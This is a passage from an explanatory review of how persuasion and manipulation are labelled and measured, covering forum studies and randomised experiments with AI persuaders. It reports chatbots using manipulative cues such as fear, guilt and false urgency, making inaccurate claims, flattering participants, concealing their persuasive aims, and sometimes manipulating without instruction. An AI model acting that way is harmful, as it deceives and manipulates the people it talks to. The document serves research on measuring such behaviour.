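If we treat the kappa of 0.12 that Gretz and colleagues found as the correlation between two annotators' answers, then by the Spearman-Brown formula an average of five answers should have a reliability of about 0.41. This is very close to the correlation of 0.42 they found when they split their ten annotators per argument into two groups of five and compared the groups' scores. By the same formula, they would have needed about 30 annotators per argument to reach 0.8. Researchers can therefore get a stable score by asking enough people, but it will be stable only for people like the ones they asked.

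### Where the subjectivity goes

All of the effect-based figures above come from judges. Someone who favours persuasion outcomes as labels could fairly object that judges are the wrong people to ask, because what matters is whether the argument changed the recipient's mind.

Recorded outcomes leave less to the coder's judgment than tactic checklists do. Two coders who look up the same ChangeMyView thread will count the same deltas without interpreting the replies. Recording outcomes also doesn't require a list of techniques in advance. *CLAIM* uses 11 techniques, *SemEval-2020 Task 11* uses 14 and *ProBel* uses 23, and an annotator can't record a technique that isn't on the list. If an AI system persuaded people in a way nobody had named, a checklist would miss it, but a comparison of beliefs before and after might not.

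Annotators also need time to learn a checklist, which is why *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles* (2019) calls the task a poor fit for crowdsourcing. People need no such training to say whether they have changed their mind.

However, outcome labels still depend on a judgment, which the person being persuaded makes. Maria decides how much movement counts as changing her view. Her answer depends on what she already believed, just as voters' ideology predicted many of their votes on Debate.org. The lack of an agreement figure for deltas isn't evidence that they are reliable. Researchers can train annotators to apply a definition of social pressure more consistently, but training Maria to be persuaded more consistently would ruin the measurement.

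Researchers also choose the audience. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (Romberg, Maurer and colleagues, 2025) compared how experts, students and crowd workers had rated the same 304 arguments. It measured agreement between individuals and included everyone in each group. Alpha for effectiveness was 0.31 among the experts, 0.21 among the students, 0.11 among the crowd workers, and 0.09 for all three groups combined.

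They then asked how well a program that had perfectly learned one group's average scores would predict another group's. A program that matched the students' averages would miss the experts' effectiveness scores by 0.71 points on average, on a scale from 1 to 3. The gap between crowd workers and experts was smaller, at 0.53 points. The same text from an AI system could easily score well with one group and look mediocre to another.

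The wording of the question also matters, though perhaps less than expected. Fromm, Berrendorf and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Holistic View on Argument Quality Prediction*, trained language models on one collection of scored arguments and tested them on others. A model trained on ratings of how convincing arguments were could also predict how easily people could interpret arguments from other debate websites. Its predictions correlated at 0.43 with the real scores, compared with 0.48 for a model trained on those scores. This suggests that the two questions overlap a good deal, or at least that the answers to both depend on something a model can easily detect, such as careful writing.

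The same model was nearly useless on the arguments collected by Gretz and colleagues, with a correlation of 0.03. Fromm and colleagues attribute this to the different kind of text, since crowd workers had written those arguments on request. But the question had also changed, from whether an argument was convincing to whether a friend should use it in a speech, so their results can't show which change caused the poor performance.

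Outcome labels are less subjective than tactic checklists in that no annotator has to interpret the message, but only when the labels come from the people who received it. A crowd worker who guesses what most people would prefer, or an expert who rates effectiveness, has to interpret the text and then imagine an audience for it, which leaves at least as much room for disagreement as a tactic checklist does.

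### Keeping every annotator's answer

Most collections include only one gold label per item, which hides these disagreements. Romberg and colleagues argue for a "perspectivist" approach, in which researchers keep each annotator's label and record who gave it, because argument quality often has no single right answer.

Suppose ten people read the neighbour's text, and eight find it unconvincing while two find it very convincing. A majority vote would label it a failure. With the individual answers and some information about the readers, a researcher could see that the two it convinced had both just moved to the street and were anxious to fit in. Two people are too few to prove anything, but the pattern would be a good reason to test the text on more newcomers.

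Few collections allow this. Of the 103 that Romberg and colleagues reviewed, 24 provide individual labels, and 45 give no information about the annotators. In three, the researchers excluded annotators for disagreeing with the others. The collection by Lukin and colleagues is one of the better ones. It includes 20 people's responses to each item and records each person's personality, age and politics.

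Romberg and colleagues recommend that future collections draw annotators from a defined population, record relevant facts about them within privacy rules, and gather enough labels in total and from each person. They don't give a minimum number of annotators because the number depends on what the researcher wants to model.

Some disagreements may be mistakes. An annotator can misread a sentence or click the wrong button, and a researcher who keeps every answer keeps these errors too. Romberg and colleagues accept this, and their comparison of experts, students and crowd workers doesn't separate errors from sincere differences. They also warn that with few annotators, an apparent link between people's backgrounds and their answers may be a coincidence.

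Keeping each annotator's label would be useful for tactic checklists as well. If three out of five annotators see social pressure in a message from an AI system, recording the split is more informative than recording only "pressure", and it lets another researcher apply a stricter or looser standard later. A developer deciding whether to change the system would still have to decide how many readers must feel pressured before it counts as a problem.

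## Tactics found in arguments that won and lost

Researchers can put both tactic labels and effect-based labels on the same replies and check whether manipulative replies succeed more or less often than honest ones. Several studies have done this for ChangeMyView, where deltas already mark the successful replies and only the tactics need coding. The forum is too large for people to code by hand, so software usually labels the tactics.

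### Ten tactics on ChangeMyView

Freeborn and colleagues studied 3,051 discussions from the Tan corpus, with 293,297 comments. They asked a language model to name the strategies in each reply, using a word or two for each, which produced more than 1,700 phrases. A model sorted the phrases into groups, the researchers edited these down to ten categories, and a model then marked which categories each reply contained.

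To measure how promising each discussion looked apart from its tactics, they also cut the discussions off at a random point and had Llama 3 models rate, from 1 to 10, the chance that the poster would change their mind. They then put these forecasts and the tactic labels into a logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor raises or lowers the odds of a delta.

| Category | Examples | Coefficient | p-value |
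|---|---|---|---|
| Conceding and compromising | Granting a point, finding common ground | +0.86 | < 0.001 |
| Building empathy and rapport | Acknowledging emotions, expressing gratitude | +0.39 | < 0.001 |
| Establishing credibility and authority | Citing evidence, quoting sources | +0.07 | 0.298 |
| Emotional appeals and manipulation | Emotional language, personal attacks, rhetorical questions | +0.02 | 0.805 |
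| Setting boundaries and limitations | Establishing exceptions | −0.10 | 0.519 |
| Reframing and redefining | Redefining terms | −0.11 | 0.086 |
| Providing alternative perspectives | Counterexamples, other explanations | −0.14 | 0.157 |
| Using logical reasoning and evidence | Analogies, statistics, appeals to logic | −0.16 | 0.029 |
| Challenging assumptions and arguments | Pointing out flaws, dismissing arguments | −0.37 | < 0.001 |
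| Deflecting and diverting attention | Changing the topic, dismissing views | −0.48 | < 0.001 |

If the regression is an ordinary logistic one, e raised to the power of a tactic's coefficient is the factor by which the tactic multiplies the odds of success. Concession would multiply the odds by 2.4, empathy by 1.5, logical reasoning and evidence by 0.85, and emotional appeals and manipulation by 1.02. The p-value for emotional appeals and manipulation implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.87 to 1.2, so a small effect in either direction is possible but a large one is unlikely.

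That simple reading may be wrong, however, because the coefficients come from a model that also multiplies each tactic by the forecast. A model of this kind usually has the form

log-odds of success = a + b·f + c·s + d·(s × f)

where f is the forecast probability of a delta and s is 1 if the reply uses the tactic and 0 if it doesn't. Freeborn and colleagues don't specify whether the published numbers are c or d. If 0.86 is c, it describes concession only in discussions where the forecast is 0. If it is d, concession adds 0.43 to the log-odds when the forecast is 0.5, on top of whatever c is. Either way, a value near zero for emotional appeals wouldn't rule out an average effect, because the unpublished term could be large.

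The categories are also coarse. Someone who describes losing a friend in a car crash gets the same label as someone who calls the poster an idiot. If describing grief helps win deltas and insults hurt the chances, the two effects could cancel out. Deception has no category, so the model would probably code an invented statistic as logical reasoning and evidence, and insincere flattery as empathy. Deflection, which many checklists would treat as manipulative, has its own category and the most negative coefficient. The +0.02 is therefore a poor estimate of how well manipulation works.

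The forecasts were weak too. Freeborn and colleagues used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for a delta, 0 for none), to compare the models with a reference forecast that always gives the average rate. A skill score above 0 means that a forecaster beat the reference. The two Llama models scored −0.030 and −0.022, even after the researchers had rescaled the models' answers to fit the data. The models made these forecasts without tactic labels, so the scores don't show that tactics are useless for prediction. Freeborn and colleagues report that adding the tactics improved the predictions, but they don't give the resulting skill score.

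They suggest that concession works by building common ground, which makes a poster more willing to consider the evidence that follows. This is plausible, but a concession also makes the request smaller, as it did in the replies about cash gifts and DNA tests.

### What a delta reveals about the method

Suppose a coder knows that a reply won a delta and wants to work out whether it was manipulative. Bayes' theorem gives the probability:

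P(M | win) = P(win | M) × P(M) / [P(win | M) × P(M) + P(win | H) × P(H)]

If 200 of 1,000 replies were manipulative, 800 were honest, and 5 per cent of each kind won, there would be 10 manipulative winners and 40 honest ones. The probability that a winner was manipulative would be 10/50, or 20 per cent, which is what the coder would have guessed before looking at the outcome.

If the success rates differ, it is easier to work with odds:

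odds after a win = odds before × (manipulative success rate / honest success rate)

Before the outcome is known, the odds that a reply is manipulative are 200 to 800, or 0.25. If manipulative replies succeed twice as often as other replies, the odds that a winning reply is manipulative are 0.5, which is a probability of one third.

*ARGUS* counts 11,643 deltas among 1,017,724 comments on the forum, or 1.14 per cent. To make the example more realistic, we use that overall rate in the table and assume that 20 per cent of replies are manipulative.

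| Manipulative replies succeed | Honest success rate | Manipulative success rate | Probability of manipulation, given a delta | Probability of manipulation, given no delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally often | 1.14% | 1.14% | 20% | 20.0% |
| 2 times as often | 0.95% | 1.91% | 33% | 19.8% |
| 4 times as often | 0.72% | 2.86% | 50% | 19.7% |
| 10 times as often | 0.41% | 4.09% | 71% | 19.4% |
| 36 times as often | 0.14% | 5.15% | 90% | 19.2% |

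If 20 per cent of replies were manipulative, those replies would have to succeed four times as often as the rest for a reply with a delta to be as likely manipulative as not. If only 5 per cent were manipulative, they would have to succeed 19 times as often. A missing delta is almost no evidence either way, because nearly all replies fail whatever their method.

The associations that Freeborn and colleagues found are much too small for a coder to infer a reply's tactics from whether it won a delta. Even on the simple reading of their coefficients, if a fifth of replies contained a concession, knowing that a reply won a delta would raise the probability that it contained one to at most 37 per cent. For emotional appeals and manipulation, the probability would rise from 20 to at most 23 per cent, even at the top of the confidence interval.

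### Stories and loaded language

*ARGUS* avoids some of the problems with Freeborn's categories by labeling only one tactic, telling a story. Seven students judged whether each of 620 posts and comments contained a story, agreeing with a kappa of 0.40. Much of their disagreement was consistent. When the researchers split the data in half, the students' order from strictest to most lenient was the same in both halves. The researchers therefore trained a model to predict how strongly the students as a group would see a text as a story, and ran it on 963,253 comments.

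A comment one standard deviation higher on this scale had 57 per cent higher odds of winning a delta. The analysis controlled for comment length, so stories don't seem to win only because they are long. It also controlled for differences between commenters and between original posters.

The researchers then broke stories down into features. Curiosity, which means intriguing readers by leaving out details of past events, had the strongest association with deltas. More surprise was associated with 11 per cent lower odds of a delta when the researchers scored it by degree, but its presence was associated with 51 per cent higher odds when they recorded it only as present or absent. Most tactic checklists record only presence or absence, so a coder using one could reach the opposite conclusion from a coder who scores by degree.

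*ARGUS* doesn't separate true stories from invented ones. Labruna and colleagues used labels closer to a manipulation checklist. For each reply in the matched pairs, a language model wrote an analysis of six strategies, including distraction, attacks on reputation and manipulative wording, and then scored each one from 1 to 10. A small neural network trained on o3's scores picked the winning reply 64.5 per cent of the time, compared with 54 to 57 per cent when models scored the replies alone. Some of this improvement came from reading the original post, which by itself raised accuracy to between 59 and 62 per cent.

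All five models gave winning replies higher average scores on every strategy, including manipulative wording. This doesn't show that manipulation works, because the models were told to score how persuasive the message was, not how much of the strategy it contained. The scores also tended to fall between 6 and 8, even for losing replies, which would be odd if they measured the amount of distraction or personal attack in ordinary forum comments. The six strategy scores are probably closer to six ratings of overall persuasiveness.

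Labruna and colleagues also checked their method against human labels for 536 news articles, and it identified strategies better than a simpler prompt. For manipulative wording, though, the best cut-off for three of the four models was 0 on a scale that starts at 1. With those three models, the method therefore marked every article as manipulative, and it was right 91 per cent of the time because about 91 per cent of the articles had that label.

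In *Persuasion Index*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) mostly counted words and phrases. One of their 15 groups of cues is propaganda, which covers insults, loaded words such as "traitor", and bandwagon phrases such as "everyone". In 8,526 ChangeMyView replies, propaganda cues had a coefficient of +0.035, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. A more detailed version with 55 cues predicted deltas correctly 58.5 per cent of the time. Counting words misses polite lies, for example, and treats a quoted insult as propaganda even when the reply is criticising it.

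### Does evidence help?

Tan and colleagues found that winning replies linked to more outside sources, which seems to conflict with Freeborn's negative coefficient for logical reasoning and evidence. Other studies support Tan and colleagues' older result. Gong and colleagues found that evidence cues, such as numbers, links, citations and named organisations, were positively associated with winning a delta (+0.148). In *I understand your perspective*, comments that won deltas conveyed knowledge more often than human comments in general. *A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection* (2025) describes earlier work in which arguments with citations seemed more persuasive to readers.

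The conflict is smaller than it looks, because Freeborn and colleagues split evidence between two categories. One, credibility and authority, includes citing evidence and quoting sources. Its coefficient was slightly positive, but that could easily be due to chance. The other, which had the negative coefficient, combines statistics with analogies and general appeals to logic. It was the most common category, and Freeborn and colleagues warn that the model may have applied it to replies that mentioned evidence without using it well. Linking to a good source could therefore help a challenger even if general appeals to logic hurt.

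The kind of outcome may also matter. Gong and colleagues applied the same cues to four collections. One, from the AI company Anthropic, recorded how much readers agreed with a claim before and after reading an argument for it.

| What counted as success | Evidence cues | Propaganda cues |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers found the argument more convincing (UKPConvArg1) | +0.49 | +0.05 (not significant) |
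| Annotators preferred the argument (IBM pairs) | +0.14 | +0.06 (not significant) |
| The original poster awarded a delta (ChangeMyView) | +0.15 | +0.04 (not significant) |
| The reader's agreement rose by more than one point (Anthropic) | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.12 |

Evidence was associated far more strongly with crowd judgments than with any other outcome, and had no detectable association with measured belief change. This fits the general finding that judged convincingness is a weak guide to persuasion, although differences in the collections' topics, writers and text length could also explain it. Propaganda cues were associated with less belief change among Anthropic's readers and had no clear association with outcomes in the other collections.

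Evidence cues include invented figures as well as real ones, so a positive coefficient doesn't show that honest argument persuades people.

### Tactics chosen to suit the opponent

Challengers choose a tactic after reading the post, and this can completely hide the tactic's effect. For example, emotional replies could succeed one and a half times as often as plain ones with both open-minded and stubborn posters, yet show no advantage overall if challengers use them mainly when a poster seems stubborn.

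| | Emotional replies | Plain replies |
|---|---|---|
| To open-minded posters | 36 of 300 succeed (12%) | 48 of 600 succeed (8%) |
| To stubborn posters | 18 of 600 succeed (3%) | 6 of 300 succeed (2%) |
| All posters | 54 of 900 succeed (6%) | 54 of 900 succeed (6%) |

A researcher who looked only at the totals would conclude that emotion makes no difference. Comparing posters who were equally open to persuasion would fix this, but nobody observes openness directly. Freeborn's forecasts could in principle stand in for it, since a good forecaster would notice a stubborn poster, but forecasts that do no better than the average rate are probably a poor substitute.

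Some evidence suggests that the best tactic depends on the post. *I understand your perspective* describes a study by Monti and colleagues in which replies were more likely to succeed when they matched the tone or purpose of the original post, even when that meant answering conflict with conflict. If experienced challengers know this, they will choose their tactics to suit each post.

Tactics also depend on how the conversation has gone so far. In *Before Name-calling*, Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2018) collected exchanges between two people that led either to a personal attack or to a comment that won a delta. They trained a model to predict which would follow, using only the three preceding comments, and it was right 72 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Signs of a coming attack included sarcasm, swearing and accusations of not having read the other person's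 argument. If attacks rarely win deltas, this may be partly because people attack when a conversation is already going badly.

Habernal and colleagues had crowd workers rate how controversial 1,800 posts were, from 1 to 3. Posts that drew attacks but no deltas averaged 1.23, and posts that drew deltas but no attacks averaged 1.06. The difference is small, but it could make attacks look less effective than they are, since posters may be harder to persuade on controversial subjects.

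### Attacks that moderators deleted

Public copies of the forum leave out the comments that moderators deleted, but Habernal and colleagues worked with Reddit to recover them and the moderators' reasons for deleting them. Among about 2 million posts, they found that moderators had labelled only 3,866 (0.2 per cent) as personal attacks. They contrast this with an earlier study in which 19.5 per cent of comments on news articles were uncivil.

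The moderators' labels were fairly reliable. On a sample with roughly equal numbers of attacks and other comments, crowd workers' combined labels matched the moderators' 88 per cent of the time, and two groups of six workers agreed at a kappa of 0.79. That is higher than any kappa for manipulation in general, so people can evidently agree on a tactic when it is blatant enough. But when workers tried to sort 200 attacks into five textbook types, such as accusing someone of hypocrisy or of having a hidden agenda, only plain abuse was easy to identify. Many of the longer attacks mixed several types.

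Even with the deleted comments restored, there is little evidence about how well attacks persuade. If attacks won deltas at the forum's average rate of 1.14 per cent, we would expect about 44 successes among the 3,866. Insults about someone's reading ability made up 13 per cent of the attacking phrases in a sample that Habernal and colleagues analysed, so we would expect roughly six successes of that type. Only about 20 per cent of the threads containing attacks were exchanges between the original poster and one other person, so most attacks also weren't part of a one-to-one attempt to persuade the poster.

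## Randomised experiments with AI persuaders

Forum records can't show whether a tactic caused a change of mind, because challengers choose their tactics and posters choose what to read. In a randomised experiment, researchers assign at random who talks to the persuader and what instructions the persuader gets. Several teams have run such experiments with AI systems, and most also checked what the systems wrote, usually for accuracy and in one case for manipulation.

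### What random assignment adds

Suppose Maria rates her support for the crossing at 5 out of 7 after reading her neighbour's text. The text's effect on her is the difference between this rating, Y(1), and the rating she would have given at the same moment if she had never read it, Y(0):

effect on Maria = Y(1) − Y(0)

Nobody can observe both ratings. But if a coin toss decides which of 1,000 residents get the text, the two groups should be alike on average in everything else, including how open they are to persuasion. Researchers can then estimate the average effect:

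average effect = mean rating with the text − mean rating without it

If the means are 4.6 and 4.1, the text raised support by half a point on average, but its effect on Maria remains unknown.

This average can serve as a label for a text that many people read. A chatbot writes new replies for each person, so the average measures only the effect of talking to a chatbot with certain instructions. If one participant's support rises by 20 points, a researcher who labels that transcript "persuasive" is guessing what the participant would have thought without the conversation.

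The before-and-after ratings in the persuasion dataset from Anthropic's 2024 article *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* are an early example of this problem. Each row combines the argument's effect with anything else that changed the reader's view between the two ratings, so it isn't an outcome label for the argument alone.

Random assignment also prevents confounding only in the comparisons that researchers randomised. If they randomise a chatbot's instructions and then notice that conversations with more facts changed more minds, the link between facts and changed minds is still a correlation, with the same weaknesses as the tactic coefficients from ChangeMyView.

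### Persuasion gains that cost accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for two to ten turns, and rated it again. The effect was the difference between their average final rating and that of a control group who had no persuasive conversation. Conversations changed ratings 41 to 52 per cent more than a 200-word message by the same model did.

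The researchers randomised which strategy the model was told to use. The average effect was 8.34 points when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could, and 10.60 points when it was told to use facts and evidence. Moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's experiences, both did worse than the basic instruction, although campaigners value them. This is better evidence about tactics than any forum correlation, but it shows the effect of the instruction, not how well the model followed it.

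A language model with web search rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81 per cent of the claims as accurate, but this share was often lower when the AI was more persuasive. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62 per cent of claims were accurate when it was instructed to use facts and evidence, compared with 78 per cent when it was given other strategies.

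| Change to the AI system | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims rated accurate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A second model picks the reply most likely to persuade (Llama models) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Further training on successful conversations (Llama models) | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| Instructions to use fabricated information (Llama 3.1 405B) | −0.73 (not significant) | −2.51 |

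False claims could be the reason these systems persuaded more people, or a by-product of making more claims. Hackenburg and colleagues lean towards the by-product, partly because of the last row in the table. That row is weak evidence because the instruction to fabricate made only 2.51 per cent more of the claims inaccurate, a change too small to have moved opinions much even if false claims were very persuasive. The full set of conditions supports their view better, because inaccurate claims had no positive link with persuasion once the analysis controlled for the total number of claims.

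When the researchers gave models of different sizes the same training for conversation, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate, so the trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy isn't inevitable.

Still, some very inaccurate conversations would score highly under an effect-based label. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination. Conversations in the most persuasive conditions contained an average of 22.1 checkable claims, of which 29.7 per cent were inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with roughly one in the average condition.

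A tactic checklist would miss this problem too, unless the coder checked each claim.

### Whether the number of claims does the persuading

In the 2025 experiments, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, looked for the cause by slowing the AI down. They had AI systems and people try to persuade 6,923 participants by text, and compared their attitudes with those of a control group who chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The AI systems shifted attitudes 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for them.

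The AI systems wrote about 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. In a second study, some participants talked to an AI limited to roughly the debaters' length and speed. This AI made 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37, and its persuasive effect was 4.2 points smaller. It was no more persuasive than debaters who had spent eight hours practising against the AI and studying their own transcripts.

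This shows that speed and length together cause much of the AI's advantage. It doesn't isolate the effect of the number of claims, because a slower AI with shorter replies differs in other ways. Participants felt they had learned less from this AI and that its arguments were weaker, but they also felt less understood and enjoyed the conversation less.

The evidence that claims in particular drive persuasion is correlational. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect (R² = 0.89), while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the number of claims matters whether or not they are true. With only 13 groups and two counts that largely overlap, the gap between 89 and 75 per cent is weak evidence for this on its own. But accurate and inaccurate claims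 were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants were poor at noticing falsehoods. A persuader's share of inaccurate claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

Extra claims probably add less as they accumulate. At 0.3 points per claim, making 25 fewer claims should have reduced the slower AI's effect by 7.5 points, but it fell by only 4.2. Coached debaters made about 1.6 more claims per conversation, which at the same rate would add half a point. Their measured improvement was 1.0 point, too small to distinguish from zero.

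The researchers list three possible reasons why more claims would persuade more people. Each claim may add a little weight, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person, or people may take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. All three would produce the same average effect. Under the first two, an AI that makes many true claims is giving people reasons, which is rational persuasion. Under the third, it benefits from a mental shortcut, and an AI that piles up claims for that purpose comes close to manipulation as El-Sayed and colleagues define it.

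A September 2026 follow-up measured whether the change lasted, which deltas do not. Among the people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. The AI's remaining effect is hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers, but a label based on the first rating would have overstated its lasting effect nearly sevenfold.

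### True answers and false ones

Political questions rarely have a correct answer, so fact-checkers can judge the claims in a conversation but not its conclusion. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) used questions with correct answers, such as whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it shrank to the same size. Participants answered 30 questions, discussed five of them with an adviser, and could then change their answers. The researchers assigned the adviser an answer to argue for, which was sometimes false.

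In the fourth experiment, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant. In the last conversation, the adviser always disagreed with the participant's original answer and was equally likely to be right or wrong. The adviser succeeded if the participant switched to its answer. Participants started out about 90 per cent confident, so by the researchers' formula about 5 per cent would have switched by chance.

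| Adviser | Success with true answers | Success with false answers | Probability that the answer was true, given success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78% | 63% | 55% |
| Human | 65% | 33% | 66% |

The last column follows from Bayes' theorem if advisers argue for the true answer half the time. Learning that GPT-5 changed someone's mind raises the probability that it was right from 50 to only 55 per cent. A human adviser's success is a somewhat better sign of truth, but the difference between the two truth advantages was not statistically significant.

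Averaged over the first and last conversations in all four experiments, AI advisers succeeded 81 per cent of the time with true answers and 71 per cent with false ones. Jones and colleagues estimate that this gap was about 1 percentage point for people who were 50 per cent confident in their first answer and about 17 points for people who were 90 per cent confident. People usually ask chatbots about things they are unsure of, and in those cases an adviser's success is the weakest evidence that its answer was true.

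Some of the truth advantage may also come from the persuader, since a model may argue better for the answer it would have given anyway. AI advisers openly abandoned their assigned position in 8 per cent of the conversations in which it was false, but in only one of the 1,467 in which it was true. GPT-5 never did so.

An argument for a true conclusion can still be dishonest. A language model that coded the transcripts found false statements in 35 per cent of the conversations where human advisers argued for a true answer. One adviser told a participant that the helium in a balloon "makes it defy gravity". GPT-5 made false statements in about 5 per cent of such conversations. When the assigned answer was false, both GPT-5 and the human advisers made false statements in most conversations. Labelling influence by whether the person ended up right would therefore miss many bad arguments, as would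 labelling it by whether the persuasion succeeded.

### Counting manipulative cues and their effects

None of these experiments set out to count manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues did, in nine studies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants from the UK, the US and India. Each study covered one of three domains, and participants in each were randomly divided into three groups:

- One group talked to a model whose instructions gave it a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and told it to use specific manipulative cues.
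- Another talked to a model with the same kind of hidden goal and no instruction to manipulate. Its instructions also told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant.
- The control group turned over flip cards with short written arguments, most or all of them favouring one side.

In the public policy studies, participants considered a proposal such as letting police use live facial recognition. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and in the health studies they chose between two invented supplements. They gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after. They could then act on that view, for instance by signing a petition, investing a bonus payment or giving up part of the bonus for a trial of the supplement.

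The measure of belief change depended on where people started. People who already leaned towards the persuader's side, or were exactly neutral, counted as "strengthened" if they moved at least half of the remaining way to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. People who started on the other side counted as "flipped" if they crossed the midpoint. A move from 49 to 51 counted the same as one from 10 to 90, much as a delta can mark either a small or a large change of view.

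For propensity, the researchers counted replies that contained any of eight cues:

| Cue | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Appeal to fear | Exaggerates a danger or invents one |
| Appeal to guilt | Makes the person feel they have acted badly, or would by doing nothing |
| Othering and maligning | Divides people into groups and blames or disparages the outsiders |
| Doubt in the environment | Undermines trust in other people or in institutions such as the news media |
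| Doubt in one's own perception | Undermines trust in one's own memory or judgment |
| False promises | Offers a reward that is very unlikely to arrive |
| Social conformity pressure | Presses the person to follow a group's norms |
| False urgency or scarcity | Invents a deadline or a shortage |

In the public policy conversations, 30.3 per cent of replies contained a cue when the instructions called for manipulation, compared with 8.8 per cent when the instructions did not. The researchers measured this only for public policy.

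The percentages below show how many people changed their beliefs in each group, based on the study's published counts.

| Domain and outcome | Told to use cues | Given only the goal | Flip cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy, strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Public policy, flipped | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Finance, strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Finance, flipped | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Health, strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% |
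| Health, flipped | 55% | 41% | 46% |

In public policy, both versions of the model changed more beliefs than the cards did. One version gave more than three times as many manipulative replies as the other, but the two did not differ significantly in how many beliefs they changed. They also did not clearly differ in the share of people who signed petitions (40 and 39 per cent) or donated (15 per cent for both).

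However, the lack of a significant difference does not rule out a moderate one. For flipped beliefs in public policy, the data are compatible with a range from two or three percentage points fewer flips under manipulative instructions to nearly ten points more. The groups were also less different than the cue rates suggest. If cues appeared independently in each reply, about 84 per cent of people in the first group and 37 per cent in the second would have seen at least one over five replies. The true shares are probably lower, because cues are likely to cluster in some conversations, but some people in the second group certainly encountered manipulation.

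Manipulative instructions made a difference outside public policy. In finance, they strengthened more beliefs than the hidden goal alone did. In health, they both strengthened and flipped more beliefs, and the model without them strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did. The public policy result therefore can't support a general claim that manipulation adds nothing. The health results don't prove that the cues worked either, because nobody counted cues there and the two sets of instructions also differed in whether they forbade deception.

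The cards complicate comparisons between domains because they were persuasive themselves. The health cards, which participants believed were reviews from a focus group, changed more beliefs than the cards in other domains. Participants also found the model less knowledgeable and more repetitive on health. A small difference in effect between the model and the cards could therefore reflect persuasive cards or a model that performed poorly as easily as people's resistance to manipulation.

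Results also differed by country. Participants in India strengthened their beliefs about health and public policy less often than those in the UK and the US, but they were more willing to sign petitions, seek advice or give up money. The countries would therefore rank differently depending on whether researchers labelled persuasion by belief or by action.

### Which cues went with success

Akbulut and colleagues also checked whether conversations containing a particular cue were more likely to end in a change of belief or behaviour. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change. Othering and maligning, and raising doubts about the person's environment, were associated with more change of belief.

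The researchers did not randomise the individual cues, so a model may have appealed to guilt because the participant was already resisting. They treat these results as exploratory. They tested many combinations without correcting for the number of tests, so some findings are likely due to chance. They also revised the results after finding an error in their data filtering.

Jones and colleagues faced the same problem with flattery, the tactic most strongly associated with success in their experiments. A chatbot might flatter someone because they have started to agree. To reduce this risk, they looked only at the chatbot's first message and controlled for how the participant had opened the conversation. Flattery was still associated with about 2.5 times the odds of success. That makes it a good candidate for random assignment, which they say would be necessary to establish a cause.

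### How well the judge recognised the cues

The cue rates depend on a language model judge that labelled the cues in every reply. The judge was right on 94.8 per cent of the examples that outside experts had labelled as clear cases. It matched human labels on only 57.3 per cent of a harder set, which the researchers drew from replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged.

People agreed no better on the hard cases. Experts who labelled a small sample agreed with the judge at an alpha of 0.15 and with laypeople at an alpha of −0.046, slightly worse than chance. The researchers take this as a sign that the judge had learned something closer to the experts' standard. But 0.15 is very low, below almost every agreement figure for tactics or effects in earlier studies.

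False alarms matter most for the 8.8 per cent figure and could account for more than half of it. The judge's scores on the clear cases imply that it wrongly flagged about 5 per cent of the examples without a cue. In a separate test, it flagged 1.9 per cent of replies in simulated conversations where the model was only helping someone to decide, which suggests that the false alarm rate is lower in practice. So the model probably did manipulate at times without being told to, though exactly how often is uncertain.

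### Telling people what the chatbot is trying to do

Researchers can also investigate the method behind an effect by telling people about that method and seeing how much of the effect remains. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, did this with 1,500 UK adults and 60 policy issues on which earlier chatbots had been especially persuasive. All participants talked to GPT-5.6 Terra, which had instructions to persuade them with facts and evidence and to hide that goal. They all also read that the conversation came from a campaign promoting the policy.

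One group saw no additional information. A second saw a prominent label identifying the content as AI-generated. The third saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to conceal its aim. The chatbot had no information about which group a person was in, so it could not adapt to the group.

| What people saw | Average rise in support (0–100 scale) |
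|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

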